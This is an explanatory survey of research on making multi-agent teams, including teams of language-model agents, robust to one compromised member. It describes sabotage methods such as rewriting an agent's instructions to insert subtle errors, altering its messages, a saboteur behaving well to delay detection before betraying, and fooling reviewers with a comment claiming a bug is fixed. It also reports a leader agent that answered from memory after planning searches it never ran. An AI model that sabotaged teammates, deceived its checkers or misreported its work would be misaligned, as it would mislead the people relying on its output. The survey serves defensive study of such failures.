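The agent can do better by watching what its partner does. Suppose one partner in ten is compromised, and that an honest partner visibly helps in 90 per cent of rounds and a compromised one in 30 per cent. A round without help is seven times as likely with a compromised partner (70 per cent against 10), so by Bayes' rule each such round multiplies by seven the odds that the partner is compromised.

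| What the agent has seen | Chance that the partner is compromised | Average pay from relying on it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 9.0 | Rely on it |
| One round without help | 44% | 5.6 | Rely on it |
| Two rounds without help | 84% | 1.6 | Act alone |

An agent that knew from the start which partners were compromised would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per round on average. Always relying on the partner earns 9.0 and always acting alone earns 4.0. In a long game, an agent that learns from its partner's behaviour can come close to 9.4.

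### Hidden types and changing beliefs

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In a Bayesian game, players have hidden characteristics, called types, and act on beliefs about one another's types. Here, each agent randomly receives a type, either cooperative or compromised, at the start of each game and keeps it until the game ends. At most one agent is compromised, and the attacker replaces each action that agent chooses with another.

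Let θ be the full list of types and H_i everything that agent i has observed and done so far. The agent's belief is p(θ | H_i), the probability of each possible list given that history. Li and colleagues use this to distinguish two goals:

- Ex ante: max_π E_p(θ)[ min_α V_θ ]
- Ex interim: max_π E_p(θ | H)[ min_α V_θ ]

V_θ is the team's expected reward if the agents' types are θ. The ex ante goal weights each V_θ by how likely θ was before the game, and the ex interim goal weights it by how likely θ is now. Li and colleagues say most earlier defences use the ex ante goal, including two by Phan and colleagues from 2020 and 2021 that treat every agent as a possible attacker. In the partner example, an ex ante agent uses the same policy for reliable and treacherous partners, whereas an ex interim agent changes its policy after the second round in which its partner doesn't help.

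Li and colleagues seek an equilibrium in which no honest agent could do better, given its beliefs, by changing its policy, and the attacker could not do more harm by changing its own. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, but it may require agents to choose actions at random. Random choice helps in their simplest test, where two agents play 100 rounds and score either by choosing the same action or by choosing different ones, depending on the state of the game. A compromised partner could spoil every round against a predictable agent, but an agent that picks at random still scores in about half of them.

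They also prove that, as a game goes on, the ex interim policy does at least as well against the worst possible attacker as the ex ante one. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, so it does not cover the early rounds. An attacker can also delay that convergence by behaving well. In the partner example, each helpful round divides the odds that the partner is compromised by three. After three helpful rounds, the agent puts the risk at about 0.4 per cent, and a compromised partner that has been waiting can then betray it.

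#### The training procedure

Bayes' rule requires an agent to know how honest and compromised teammates would behave, which it can't know once it is deployed. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, extends a standard method called MAPPO and repeats these steps:

1. Chance assigns the types. Half the games have no compromised agent, and in the other half each agent is equally likely to be the one.
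2. The team plays. Each agent's belief network reads its history and estimates the types, and its policy uses both the history and the estimate.
3. Another network, the critic, learns to predict future reward.
4. The program adjusts the honest policies to raise the reward and the attacker's policy to lower it. It updates the attacker more often, so the honest agents always practise against a strong one.
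5. The program corrects the belief network by comparing its estimates with the true types, which are known during training.

After training, all the networks stay fixed and nobody tells the agents the types. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the equilibrium under certain conditions, including that the attacker learns faster than the team.

#### Results in three games

Besides the two-player game, Li and colleagues used a foraging task, in which four agents gather food on a grid, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. They trained the team five times in each game. They then trained new attackers against the finished policies and let the attackers take over each agent in turn.

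Against these attackers, EIR-MAPPO's reward came close to the most a team could achieve under attack (50 in the two-player game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). It did as well as a version that was told the true types. With no attacker, it performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Li and colleagues also tried random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81 per cent more reward than the other methods in the two-player game, 5.88 per cent more in foraging and 25.45 per cent more in StarCraft.

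One of those other methods was the same program without beliefs. In one of its StarCraft games, the compromised marine moved forward and two injured teammates retreated, apparently taking it for a healthy ally coming to shield them. This exposed a weaker marine, which the enemy killed at once. In the version with beliefs, the honest marines fired together on one enemy at a time, and healthy ones moved forward to protect the injured.

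These results can't be compared directly with Lin and colleagues' far worse ones because the battles differed. When one of four marines turns, the three honest ones still face only three enemies, whereas Lin and colleagues' team was left with four units against five. The belief-based team had also trained for exactly the threat it met, a single attacker present from the start.

### Making agents depend less on one another

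*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes a defence that needs no attackers in training. It replaces the reward r_t with

r_t − λ · I(h_t; a_t),

where I(h_t; a_t) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, a measure of how much the histories reveal about what the agents will do. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. A compromised agent influences its teammates through what they observe, so agents whose actions depend less on their observations are harder to mislead. They still react to a teammate when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

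The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the new objective is a lower bound on performance with and without attackers, so increasing it raises the guaranteed minimum for both. In six StarCraft tasks and a simulated robot swarm, the method withstood worst-case attackers better than the methods it was compared with and took less time to train. On real robots, it outperformed the best of those methods by 14.29 per cent.

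This defence loosens cooperation, whereas EIR-MAPPO has agents watch their teammates closely so that they can tell who has turned. Loose cooperation should work well when each agent can do most of the task alone. In the partner example, where cooperation earns a reward of 10 and independence earns 4, a large penalty could make an agent give up a valuable partner. Designers have to choose λ, and the paper reports no loss of ordinary performance when they choose it well.

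### When the messages are false

Agents that see only part of a situation often tell one another what they observe. A compromised member can then do harm through its messages, without taking any suspicious action itself. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces a defence called the ablated message ensemble, in which an agent bases its decision on many small samples of the messages it receives.

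During training, the agent learns to act on only k messages, drawn at random from the n − 1 it receives. After deployment, it works out what it would do from each possible group of k messages alone. If it has a fixed list of actions, it takes the one it arrived at for most groups. If its action is a quantity, such as a speed, it takes the median.

The defence works because a false message affects only the groups that contain it. For the median, Sun and colleagues require clean groups to be in the majority:

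C(n − 1 − f, k) > ½ · C(n − 1, k),

where f is the number of false messages and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. An agent in a team of ten receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs:

| False messages | Clean pairs | Pairs with a false message | Clean majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 21 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | No |

Smaller groups withstand more false messages, but larger groups give the agent more information for each recommendation. With groups of one (k = 1), the condition holds whenever fewer than half the messages are false. If only one of nine messages can be false, groups of up to four satisfy it.

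When the condition holds, the median lies between two values that clean groups recommended. As with trimming filters, the result is safe only if every value in that range is safe. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 miles per hour when clean groups suggest 40 and 50. But if some groups recommend swerving left around an obstacle and others recommend swerving right, taking the median may send the car straight into it.

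For a fixed list of actions, the winning action must have more votes than there are groups containing a false message. With pairs of messages and one liar in a team of ten, it needs at least nine of the 36 votes, which ensures that at least one pair with no false message recommended it. The agent can check this at every step without knowing which message is false.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with nine agents searching for food and ten distributors managing stocks of three products for 300 buyers. They used pairs of messages and trained some attackers to mislead a particular agent. Without a defence, the victim sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. Training against attackers didn't help, but the ensemble earned about as much with one or two false messages as with none. With three false messages, the guarantee no longer holds, but the ensemble still did better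 than the alternatives.

Like other defences based on agreement, the method can discard an honest warning that only one member sends. Such a warning appears in just eight of the 36 pairs. The guarantee also covers only what members say, so it doesn't apply to a compromised robot that sends truthful messages while blocking a doorway.

### When the learning itself is corrupted

In the methods described so far, one program trains the whole team before anything goes wrong. Some teams instead learn while they work, without a central trainer, and each agent sees only its own reward. The agents therefore estimate the team's average reward and its likely future reward, and repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours'.

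*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proved that one agent can take over a team whose members average their estimates by skipping the averaging step. The compromised agent keeps learning from its own reward and sends out its estimates, but ignores everyone else's. The others' estimates converge to its own, as happens in ordinary averaging when one member never changes its value. Because these estimates describe what counts as success, the honest agents learn policies that maximise the compromised agent's reward but, by their own estimates, serve the team.

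In one example, five agents on a grid of 36 squares each had to reach their own target without colliding with the others. After training without an attacker, all five reached their targets, but with an attacker, only the attacker did.

Later that year, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, repaired the procedure with a trimming filter. An estimate consists of many parameters. If an agent trims each one separately, an attacker can shift every parameter slightly within its permitted range, and the small shifts can add up to a large error. In the new method, the agent uses each neighbour's parameters to calculate a single number for the current situation, then applies the trimming filter to these numbers. An attacker can still send any parameters, but they affect the agent only through that number.

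If each honest agent has at most f compromised neighbours and the network is (2f+1)-robust, the honest agents' estimates converge and their policies approach a local optimum for the honest team. As in federated learning, the remaining error depends on how much the honest members differ, here in their rewards. If all honest agents receive the same reward, false messages do no lasting damage to their estimates.

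Figura and colleagues tested the repair with five agents on the same kind of grid. One agent pursued only its own reward, sent constant values or worked against the others. Without trimming, the honest agents did badly in all three cases. With f = 1, they learned nearly optimal policies, and trimming did almost no harm when every agent was honest. The proof covers only simple linear models and assumes that the attacker's behaviour eventually stabilises, whereas the tests used neural networks and attackers that kept changing. Every agent could also see the whole grid and everyone's actions, which many real teams can't.

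### A test on 18 tasks

The experiments described so far each use a few small tasks, so it is hard to tell which findings are general. In October 2025, Li and colleagues published a much larger study of robustness (performance during a disturbance) and resilience (recovery after it). They used 18 tasks in four simulators based on real robots or real data, covering robot hands handling objects, groups of small drones, traffic lights, and voltage control in a power grid.

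They trained teams with three standard methods and 34 combinations of settings, five times each. They tested every team without a disturbance, during each of 13 disturbances and after each one, for 27 tests per team. Six disturbances corrupted what agents observed, six corrupted their actions, and one changed the environment, for example by altering an object's mass. In total, they ran 82,620 experiments.

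Teams that cooperated better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. A good score in ordinary tests is therefore poor evidence that a team can survive a serious attack.

Protection against one kind of disturbance also didn't reliably extend to another. Teams that withstood corrupted actions could fail when observations were corrupted, and teams that withstood slight disturbances to every agent could fail when one agent was disturbed more strongly. The study describes EIR-MAPPO, for example, as still vulnerable to corrupted observations, whereas Li and colleagues found in the 2023 paper that it withstood observation noise that wasn't part of its training. Both findings may be right, since the 2023 tests covered only three small games.

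Third, the study found that ordinary training settings, such as learning rates, had a larger effect than the choice of method in nine of the 18 tasks. Letting the critic learn faster than the policies usually helped. Giving all agents the same network usually did harm, partly because a disturbance that misleads one copy can mislead the others. However, the study still recommends a shared network for teams whose members all do the same job.

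With the best settings for each task, performance rose by 53 per cent in normal conditions, 35 per cent during disturbances and 60 per cent in recovery. These gains are probably optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same three measures they reported. The figures therefore reflect what tuning can achieve when the designer knows the disturbances in advance.

The study provides less evidence about a fully compromised member. In its tests that disturbed a single agent's actions, that agent followed the harmful policy only a fifth of the time and its normal policy otherwise, which resembles an intermittent fault more than a full compromise.

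### From games to other teams

Most evidence that training can protect a team against a member that an attacker fully controls comes from games, whose rules limit the harm it can do. In the StarCraft tests, a compromised marine can't shoot its teammates. In the foraging task, Li and colleagues turned collisions off because an attacker could have used them to block the others permanently. A real warehouse robot can block a corridor or ram another robot, so these tests may understate the danger.

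How many members a team can lose and still succeed also depends on the game. The belief-based marines could do without one member, but Lin and colleagues' five units apparently couldn't. To predict how a team of delivery drones would fare, a designer needs to know how many drones the job requires, and StarCraft win rates don't provide that number.

The attack results transfer better than the defence results. A single game is enough to show that a team can perform almost perfectly with reliable partners and collapse when one turns against it, so good ordinary performance in other tasks can't rule out the same weakness. A defence that succeeds in one game may fail in another task or against another kind of disturbance, as the 2025 study found. The trial on real robots is encouraging, but it covers only one task.

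Language-model agents in a team usually get their roles from written instructions, not from thousands of games played together for a shared reward. They may never have learned to depend on particular partners, but they also have not practised recognising one that has turned against them. EIR-MAPPO's belief network learned from games in which the traitor's identity was given. A designer could stage such games for language-model agents by planting saboteurs, but the agents would learn to recognise only the kinds of sabotage the designer included.

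## Which team structures lose least when one member is bad?

Teams of language-model agents lose least when several members work on the same question and an honest member compares their answers. They lose most when everything depends on one member, either because it alone does part of the work or because all the others communicate through it. The designer settles this by giving each agent a role and choosing whose messages it reads. Four arrangements are common:

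- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from a planner to a coder to a tester.
- In a flat group, the agents exchange messages as equals.
- In a hierarchy, a higher-level agent directs or judges the others, who may also talk to one another.
- In a star, all communication passes through a hub.

### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared the first three structures. They took six existing systems, two of each structure, and used two methods to make one agent in each system faulty without telling the others. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but alters its messages, normally replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each with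 wrong ones.

The systems worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations of ambiguous sentences and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers. Two of the six systems can only write code. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models now several generations old. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | GPT-4o, no fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average drop |
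|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |
| Flat group | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Chain | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |

The average drops that Huang and colleagues report as percentages (5.5 for hierarchies, 10.5 for flat groups and 23.7 for chains) are points on the 100-point scale. As a share of the score without a fault, the drops were about 9, 17 and 39 per cent respectively. The largest single drop, 37 points, was in chains of GPT-4o agents under AutoTransform. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was also better at sabotage because it more reliably followed the instruction to make subtle errors.

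Performance fell most in code generation, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by arithmetic (9.9), text evaluation (5.4) and translation (4.7). One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a slightly worse translation still gets most of the points.

### What the averages hide

Programming is the only task that all six systems performed, so it allows the fairest comparison. These are the percentages of problems solved with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

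| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | No fault | With fault | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Hierarchy | 3 | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 4 | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5 | Code engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 3 | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |

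Here the three structures no longer form a clear ranking. AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost exactly as many points as MetaGPT, a chain, and the flat groups did no better than the chains. Only MAD stands out. Its two debaters answer the same problem and a judge decides between them, so the judge always has an honest answer to compare with a faulty debater's. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. This explanation supports having several versions, which a hierarchy doesn't guarantee.

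Errors that looked plausible did the most damage. On the programming problems, logic errors lowered the six systems' average score from 64.7 to 39.2, while syntax errors lowered it only to 47.8. Conspicuous errors occasionally helped. In one Camel run, the second agent noticed an inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed a bug that was already there.

Huang and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other models. With Llama-3.1-70B and AutoTransform, the hierarchies lost 9.2 points, the flat groups 37.8 and the chains 61.9. With AutoInject, the hierarchies again lost least, at 20.5 points, but the flat groups lost more than the chains, 40.2 points against 35.1. The evidence that hierarchies lose least is therefore stronger than the evidence for how flat groups and chains rank.

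They also compared a star of four agents with a fully connected group of four on the arithmetic questions. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the method, and the connected group's fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. There were only 50 questions, so the star lost three or four correct answers and the connected group lost four or six. That difference is too small to be strong evidence that the star is more resilient.

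### A reviewer and the right to object

Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs on the weaker structures. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message, checks it and corrects errors before passing it on. The Challenger is an addition to each agent's instructions that allows it to dispute what it receives. Many agents only carry out their assigned step, even when they could spot a mistake in someone else's. For Self-collaboration, the chain of three, the percentages of programming problems solved were:

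| Repair | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline figure, that the repairs recover "up to 96.4%" of the loss, comes from a single entry in this table, so it applies to one system, one task and one kind of fault. AutoTransform lowered the system's score by 32.9 points (76.2 − 43.3), and the two repairs together recovered 31.7 of them (75.0 − 43.3), or 96.4 per cent. The figure is the share of lost points recovered, not the share of errors the reviewer caught. With AutoInject, the same calculation gives 93 per cent.

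These gains are large, and the repairs barely changed the score when nobody was faulty. But the Inspector was always honest. It reads and can rewrite every message, so a compromised Inspector would have the powers of a compromised hub. An honest reviewer can also accept faulty work too easily. Huang and colleagues found that all six systems accepted a faulty program once someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected.

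### A hierarchy with nothing to compare

A later study seems to contradict the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three structures on 100 tasks, including web navigation, software repair and office work, with newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between honest agents. The flat structure still completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for the chain and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchy.

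The labels, however, describe different designs. In this study's hierarchy, a supervisor gives the task to a single worker and has no other source of evidence. The "flat" structure is the chain with one extra link, so the worker's findings reach the agent that makes the final decision directly as well as through a verifier. Nearly all of its advantage came from that link. When the message carrying the findings to the verifier was lost, the flat structure's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's. When the fault occurred before the worker reported its findings, the difference was less than one point.

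Switching to the flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for switching to a different model. The other two structures scored very low partly because the test could count a correct answer as a failure if the supporting evidence had not arrived. The extra link protects only against a damaged message. A compromised worker would send the same false findings along both routes, and the team would need a second worker to contradict it.

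*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness as an attack. If the leader accepts one worker's answer without checking it against others, anyone who controls that worker controls the result. Language models tend to state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so the leader can't rely on tone to spot errors. The paper reports this pattern in 53 per cent of the recorded runs it examined. In one run, the leader planned four searches and then answered from memory without doing any. Such runs show that leaders often skip checks, but they aren't evidence of attacks.

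A chain can also become more resilient if later agents can send work back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes MAS-FIRE, an experiment in which Jia and colleagues inserted faults into three architectures. Designs with such feedback loops neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that made a one-way chain collapse.

### How far one stubborn agent can pull the rest

None of these experiments put the bad member in each possible position in turn. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, did so, using a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. Under plain averaging, one member that never moves eventually captures everyone. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members also stay attached to the opinion they started with, which limits the capture:

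b_i(t+1) = γ_i · s_i + (1 − γ_i) · α_i · b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i) · (1 − α_i) · Σ_j w_ij · b_j(t).

Its parts are:

- b_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, given as a probability for each possible answer.
- s_i is the opinion it held before the discussion.
- γ_i is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that first opinion.
- α_i is its resistance to peers, the share of the remaining weight that it gives to its own current opinion.
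- w_ij is the trust weight it gives to neighbour j. These weights add up to one.

Suppose γ is one third and α is one half. An agent's new opinion is then one third its first opinion, one third its current opinion and one third its neighbours' average. Once opinions stop changing, the current opinion equals the new one and drops out of the calculation, which leaves the first opinion and the neighbours with half the weight each. Abedini and colleagues call the neighbours' part of this final weight the effective peer pull:

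ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

This number is the agent's susceptibility, here 0.5. It is 0 for an agent that ignores everyone else and 1 for an agent that gives no weight to its first opinion.

Now let one agent be completely stubborn (γ = 1). Its share, r, is the weight of its first opinion in the final average of all N agents' opinions. If w is the trust weight that honest neighbours give it, then:

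- As the hub of a star: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N
- As an equal member of a fully connected group: r = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N · (1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- As a leaf (an outer member) of a star: r = 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N · (1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

For seven agents with a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention to all neighbours (w = 1/6), the formulas give:

| Attacker's position | Share of the team's final opinion | Share of an average honest member's opinion |
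|---|---|---|
| Hub | 57% | 50% |
| Equal member | 27% | 14% |
| Leaf | 20% | 6% |

The second column includes the attacker's own unchanged opinion, which makes up one seventh of the average in every case. The third column leaves it out and shows only the damage to the other members, which varies far more between positions.

The hub's formula does not contain w because the leaves hear nobody else, so giving the hub a lower relative weight makes no difference. A leaf can influence the other leaves only through the hub, and its influence weakens at each step. In this team, a hub attacker controls more than half of the final opinion once susceptibility exceeds 0.42. With susceptibility at 0.5, an equal member would need 71 per cent of everyone's attention to do the same, and a leaf could not do it even with all of the hub's attention.

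### Do real agents behave this way?

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on discussions among agents running on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task, reporting a probability for every option in each of ten rounds. They never saw the model's equation, and the researchers fitted its parameters to the discussions afterwards.

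The fitted model accounted for between 85 and 98 per cent of the variation in the reported opinions, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the first seven rounds and used to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent. The fit was worst for the smallest language model, from Mistral. Predicting the last three rounds is a fairly easy test, because opinions usually settle before the tenth round. The results support the equation as a description of how opinions drift in such discussions, but they are weaker evidence on whether one unusually persuasive argument could make its predictions fail.

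In the attack tests, one of six agents received a random wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. Using only questions that the honest agents got right without an attacker, Abedini and colleagues counted how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. This happened in 65 per cent of cases when the attacker was the hub, 33 per cent when the group was fully connected and 24 per cent when the attacker was a leaf. The order matches the formulas, but the percentages are not directly comparable with the calculated shares because they count changed answers, not the weight of an opinion.

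### Is a leader a safeguard or a weakness?

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies, while Abedini and colleagues warn that a central member is the most dangerous one to lose. The two results are compatible because they concern bad members in different positions. In their main tests, Huang and colleagues corrupted a debater or a solver but never the judge, so they measured how well an honest leader copes with a bad subordinate. Abedini and colleagues' results agree for the matching case, where an attacker at a leaf did less harm than one who was an equal member of a connected group.

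In tests by Huang and colleagues, teams did worse when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out. Camel solved 25.3 per cent of the programming problems with a faulty instructing agent and 29.3 per cent with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT solved 22.0 per cent with a faulty product manager and 26.8 per cent with a faulty coder. In a test of AgentVerse with two faulty agents, the team answered seven of the 50 arithmetic questions correctly when AutoTransform corrupted the solver and a critic, but only one when it corrupted the solver and the planner.

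Whether a star is riskier than a connected group therefore depends on whether the bad member results from a random fault or a deliberate attack. Suppose a fault is equally likely to strike any of the six agents in the experiment by Abedini and colleagues. It hits the hub one time in six and a leaf the other five, so the average rate of corrupted answers is (65 + 5 × 24)/6, or about 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the connected group. An attacker who can choose a target will choose the hub, which raises the rate to 65 per cent. A star is a reasonable design against random faults, but a poor one against deliberate attack unless the hub is much better protected than the other members.

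### Rotating or duplicating the leader

If members take turns leading, a compromised member leads only part of the time. In a team of seven that changes leader with every task, the compromised member leads one task in seven. Rotation suits a series of separate, reversible tasks better than a single long project, where the compromised member is certain to get its turn and may do something that later leaders can't undo.

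Rotation works better if the other members can reject a leader's proposal. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* compares two such systems in a simulation. One appoints a new leader after every rejected proposal, and the other gives each leader up to three attempts. In both, the time to reach a decision rose almost in proportion to the number of bad leaders in a row, while the paper's own leaderless design always took about 221 seconds. With only one bad member, the delay is modest, at most one extra round in the first system and three in the second.

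The greater danger is a bad proposal that the others accept. In Castro and Liskov's replicated service, the leader only assigns numbers to requests, and the other replicas can check those numbers. A language-model leader may also divide up the problem, decide which documents each worker sees and summarise the results. The workers can vote on the summary, but they can't easily tell if the leader withheld a document. Letting workers see the original task and one another's raw answers removes much of the leader's power, but requires more communication.

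The alternative is to have several members do the leader's job at once. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* has a group of evaluators who all grade every answer. *MAS-Shield* (2025) does the same for reviewers, drawing auditors at random from a pool so that an attacker can't know in advance which ones will check a given answer. It assumes that fewer than a third of the pool is compromised. If one auditor in a pool of seven is bad, a single random auditor is the bad one in a seventh of cases. A panel of three includes the bad auditor in three sevenths of cases, but the two honest auditors outvote it whenever they agree. The panel needs two more model calls per check than a single auditor, and it adds little protection if all three auditors run on the same model and overlook the same mistakes.

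### Letting a program design the structure

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, trained a language model to design resilient teams. They define resilience as

R = (1/F(0)) · ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

where F(p) is the team's accuracy when each agent, in each round, has a probability p of giving a random answer. A team that keeps its full accuracy at every error rate scores 1. The agents answer alone, revise their answers twice after reading their neighbours' and then take a majority vote.

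Measuring R for one team of ten can take hours, so ResMAS first trains a small neural network on about 6,350 examples to predict whether a team with a given structure will solve a given problem. The network was right on 86 per cent of about 1,600 other examples kept back for testing. The designing model then proposes structures with a fixed number of agents and a maximum number of links, and learns from the predicted scores. Finally, a stronger model rewrites each agent's instructions, using examples in which neighbours had corrected or misled that agent.

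On mathematics, general knowledge and chess problems, ResMAS beat four other design methods in all 27 combinations of task and team size, leading the best of them by 0.002 to 0.09. In one example with ten agents and ten links, it gave every agent the same number of links, while a competing method attached several agents to one central member. This is consistent with the warning about hubs, but it is only one example.

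Better instructions seem to account for much of the gain. On mathematics with ten agents and ten links, ResMAS scored 0.81, a random network with improved instructions scored 0.79, and a designed network with plain instructions scored 0.49. The improved instructions told agents to examine their neighbours' answers critically and to watch for misleading information, much as the Challenger does.

ResMAS offers only indirect evidence about a compromised member. The failures it tests are random, so they affect different agents in different rounds and rarely support the same wrong answer, whereas a saboteur stays in place and repeats its claim. The ResMAS score also averages over error rates up to 100 per cent, at which no agent gives a considered answer, so a structure could score well without being the best protection against one bad member in ten.

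### The price of more links

Connecting every agent to every other avoids a hub but takes more messages. In each round, a fully connected team of seven sends 42 messages, compared with 12 in a star if the hub and each leaf exchange one message each way. Extra links also added little resilience in the ResMAS tests. With ten agents on mathematics problems, the score was 0.81 with 10, 20 or 30 links.

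More links also give a false claim more ways to spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim with one of six agents running on Grok 4.3. About a third of that agent's direct neighbours adopted the claim, however many links there were, so it convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours with two links per agent, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. When the discussion continued on 12 of the 36 tasks, the claim reached 20 per cent of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33 per cent in both denser ones.

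Niu and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off with a simple condition. If each agent has k links, the number should satisfy

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ),

where k* is the number of links an agent needs to reach the required accuracy by majority vote, q is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim it receives, and τ is the average number of times a misled agent passes the claim along each link. Below the upper limit, each misled agent misleads fewer than one other on average, so the error tends to die out.

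In one example, 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, and raising that to 90 per cent takes at least 16 links per agent. If τ is 0.12 and agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, 16 to 24 links per agent meet both requirements. If they adopt two thirds, the upper limit falls to about 12, below the 16 needed for accuracy, so no number of links meets both. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently and that an agent with more links sends more messages in total. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links don't make it easier for an error to take hold.

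In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how links between six GPT-3.5 agents spread both wrong and right answers. They forced one agent at a time to give a wrong answer to questions the team had answered correctly, and removed links until only a chain remained. The chain reduced the influence of the wrong answer by up to 19 per cent compared with the fully connected group. But when they gave one agent the right answer to a question the team had got wrong, the fully connected group made 10.5 per cent better use of it than the chain did. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

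The chain contained errors best in Shen and colleagues' study but came last in Huang and colleagues' study because the teams divided their work differently. Shen and colleagues' agents all worked on the same question, and the chain only limited who read whose answer. In MetaGPT or Self-collaboration, each agent does a different job, so no other agent has its own version of the faulty coder's program. Having few links protects a team whose members can each do the whole task, but a team of specialists needs someone to duplicate or check each specialist's work.

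## Do more members, or more discussion, dilute one bad member?

More members dilute one bad member's vote, but the mistakes that honest members share limit the gain. Discussion is less dependable because it can correct a wrong majority but can also let one bad member talk the others out of a right answer.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a team votes on a yes-or-no question, every vote counts equally, and each honest member is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A saboteur knows the right answer and always votes against it. Three honest members get the vote right if all three are right or exactly two are:

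0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If one of the three is the saboteur, both honest members have to be right, which happens 0.8² = 64.0% of the time.

In a team of seven honest members, at least four must be right. There are 35 ways to choose four members from seven, 21 ways to choose five and 7 ways to choose six, so the team's accuracy is

35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 96.7%.

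With one saboteur, four of the remaining six must be right:

15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ = 90.1%.

The saboteur lowers accuracy by 25.6 percentage points in the team of three but only 6.6 in the team of seven. Still, a team of three with a saboteur does worse than one honest member working alone, and a team with a saboteur needs seven members to match an honest team of three. Further saboteurs do more damage than the first. In a team of seven, accuracy falls to 73.7 per cent with two saboteurs and to 41.0 per cent with three.

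### Mistakes that members share

These calculations assume that honest members err independently. Suppose instead that they all make the same mistake on 10 per cent of questions. On the rest they err independently and are each right 88.9 per cent of the time, so each member's overall accuracy is still 80 per cent.

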